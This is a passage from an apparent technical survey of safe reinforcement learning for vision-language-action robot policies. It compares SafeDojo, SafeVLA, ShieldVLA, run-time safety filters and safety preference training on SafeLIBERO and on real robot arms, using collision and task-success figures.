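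The policy learns by *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The program imagines 16 attempts from the same starting image and compares each one with the group's average. It computes a relative reward A_r and a relative cost A_c for each attempt, and reinforces attempts with a high value of

A_r − ηA_c

Here η is the Lagrange multiplier, which the program adjusts by the usual rule with a step size of 0.05.

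GRPO needs some attempts to succeed. If all 16 attempts in a group fail and earn about the same reward, comparing them gives almost no information about how to complete the task. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time has at least one success in 56% of such groups, while one that succeeds once in a million attempts almost never has any. SafeDojo's starting policy had learned from collision-free demonstrations and already completed 52% of its tasks, so GRPO didn't have to do the hardest part of the search, which is finding the first successes.

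The multiplier η has little time to adjust. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, and an average cost of 0.3, which is 0.1 over the budget, raises η by just 0.005 per update. The results therefore depend heavily on its starting value. On one task, the robot succeeded without a collision in 58% of episodes when η started at 0.2, compared with 38% when it started at 0.1 and 26% at 0.6. In practice, the multiplier is close to a fixed penalty that the designer has to tune.

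### How SafeDojo performed

The main test was SafeLIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm moves household objects past an obstacle. The table shows averages over its 16 tasks with the obstacle near the target object, as in training. All seven methods start from the same policy. WMPO and WoVR also train in video world models but have no safety constraint. AEGIS, from *VLSA* (2025), is a filter that corrects unsafe actions at run time. The collision figures average the per-task rates and include failed episodes.

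| Method | Completed | Completed without a collision | Episodes with a collision | Collision episodes per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 36.1% | 0.69 |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 18.5% | 0.57 |
| PPO | 54.1% | 39.9% | 38.6% | 0.71 |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 28.8% | 0.53 |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 35.6% | 0.59 |
| WoVR | 50.6% | 37.6% | 40.5% | 0.80 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 27.3% | 0.42 |

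SafeDojo did best on three of the four measures. AEGIS had the fewest collisions but completed far fewer tasks, so it had more collisions per success than SafeVLA. SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA comes mostly from completing more tasks. Their collision rates are close, and about 17% of each method's successes included a collision.

The safety head had learned about obstacles near the target, and SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA almost disappeared when the obstacle was in a new position, farther from the target but in the arm's path. SafeDojo then completed 49.6% of tasks without a collision and SafeVLA 49.5%. SafeVLA collided in slightly fewer episodes, 24% compared with 26%.

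Each method had ten trials on each of five tasks with real robot arms. SafeDojo completed 38 of its 50 trials, 35 of them without touching the obstacle. WoVR completed 33, but only 11 without contact. SafeVLA completed 20, 18 of them without contact. The gap in safe successes is large, though ten trials per task is a small sample.

### Where the harm goes

SafeDojo still needs unsafe episodes for training. For each group of four tasks, the world model and the safety head learned from 1,500 simulated episodes, half of which contained a collision. The policy then trained in generated video, which added no further collisions. By comparison, one SafeVLA policy accumulated 4,282 unsafe episodes in the simulator, 5.7 times the 750 that SafeDojo used for a whole group. The real-robot data consisted only of 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

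The video model therefore replaces most of the simulated collisions with imagined ones, and the real robot has no collisions during training. The policy's safety is first tested in the real world after training is finished. In that sense, SafeDojo avoids exploring in the real world, whereas SOOPER explores there under a safety limit.

The method's safety depends on how accurately it predicts risk. On data held back from training, the safety head ranked a step with contact above a step without contact 91% to 97% of the time. That is good accuracy for recorded behaviour, but training changes how the policy behaves and rewards any action whose risk the safety head underestimates. On the task used for the multiplier tests, the predicted cost ended at 0.10, half the budget, yet the policy hit the obstacle in 28% of simulated episodes. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that keeping the predicted cost within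 the limit doesn't establish that the real cost is within it.

*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes similar training without a safety constraint. It suggests keeping imagined episodes short and the policy close to its starting point, so that the policy has less chance to exploit the world model's errors. SafeDojo limits the size of each update but does not penalize drift from the starting policy over many updates. Its labels also record only whether contact occurred, so a light touch counts the same as a hard blow.

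### Safety labels without a contact sensor

SafeDojo's safety head needs a simulator that reports every contact, whereas *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) needs only one label per episode, safe or unsafe. A separate vision model scores every frame on criteria such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. ShieldVLA then uses the episode labels to convert these scores into a safety margin ℓ, positive for safe frames and negative for unsafe ones.

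A safety critic learns the worst margin still to come, instead of a sum of future costs. Ignoring discounting, the value of a state is

V(s) = max over policies of the smallest future ℓ

If V is negative, even the best policy will eventually cause harm. A robot moving too fast to stop before a shelf has a negative V, although it hasn't touched anything yet. During training, the program improves the policy's reward in states where the critic rates the policy's action as safe, and improves only its safety elsewhere. CRPO switches between the same two aims, but for the whole policy at once.

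In five simulated environments, ShieldVLA completed more tasks without harm than SafeVLA and had a lower average cost. With a small wheeled robot, for example, the safe success rate rose from 34% to 54% and the average cost fell from 14.6 to 6.9. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the graded margins with a plain collision signal, the cost fell to 2.8, but safe success dropped to 31%. The graded margins helped the robot succeed more often but also led to more harm, much as LS3 did on the pushing task.

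Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that the critic needs enough experience near the safety boundary, which is hard to get where harm is very rare. They have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

### Adding safety after training

A designer can also leave the policy unchanged and correct its actions as it runs. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) uses sensor data to build a safety function around nearby obstacles, and adjusts any movement that would bring the arm or the object it holds too close to them. On SafeLIBERO, this filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2% for the VLA π₀.₅, and the robot also completed more tasks. AEGIS, however, lowered task success in SafeDojo's tests, so a filter's effect on the task depends on how it is built and on the policy it corrects.

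Fan and colleagues tried a third approach, which needs no more exploration after the policy has produced a set of episodes. They ran π₀.₅ 1,600 times in simulation and formed 607 pairs of successful episodes. The two episodes in each pair started from the same position, but one was safe and the other unsafe, and the policy was trained to prefer the safe one. Across three training runs, the average share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. A reward for success alone could not have taught this preference, because both episodes in each pair succeeded.
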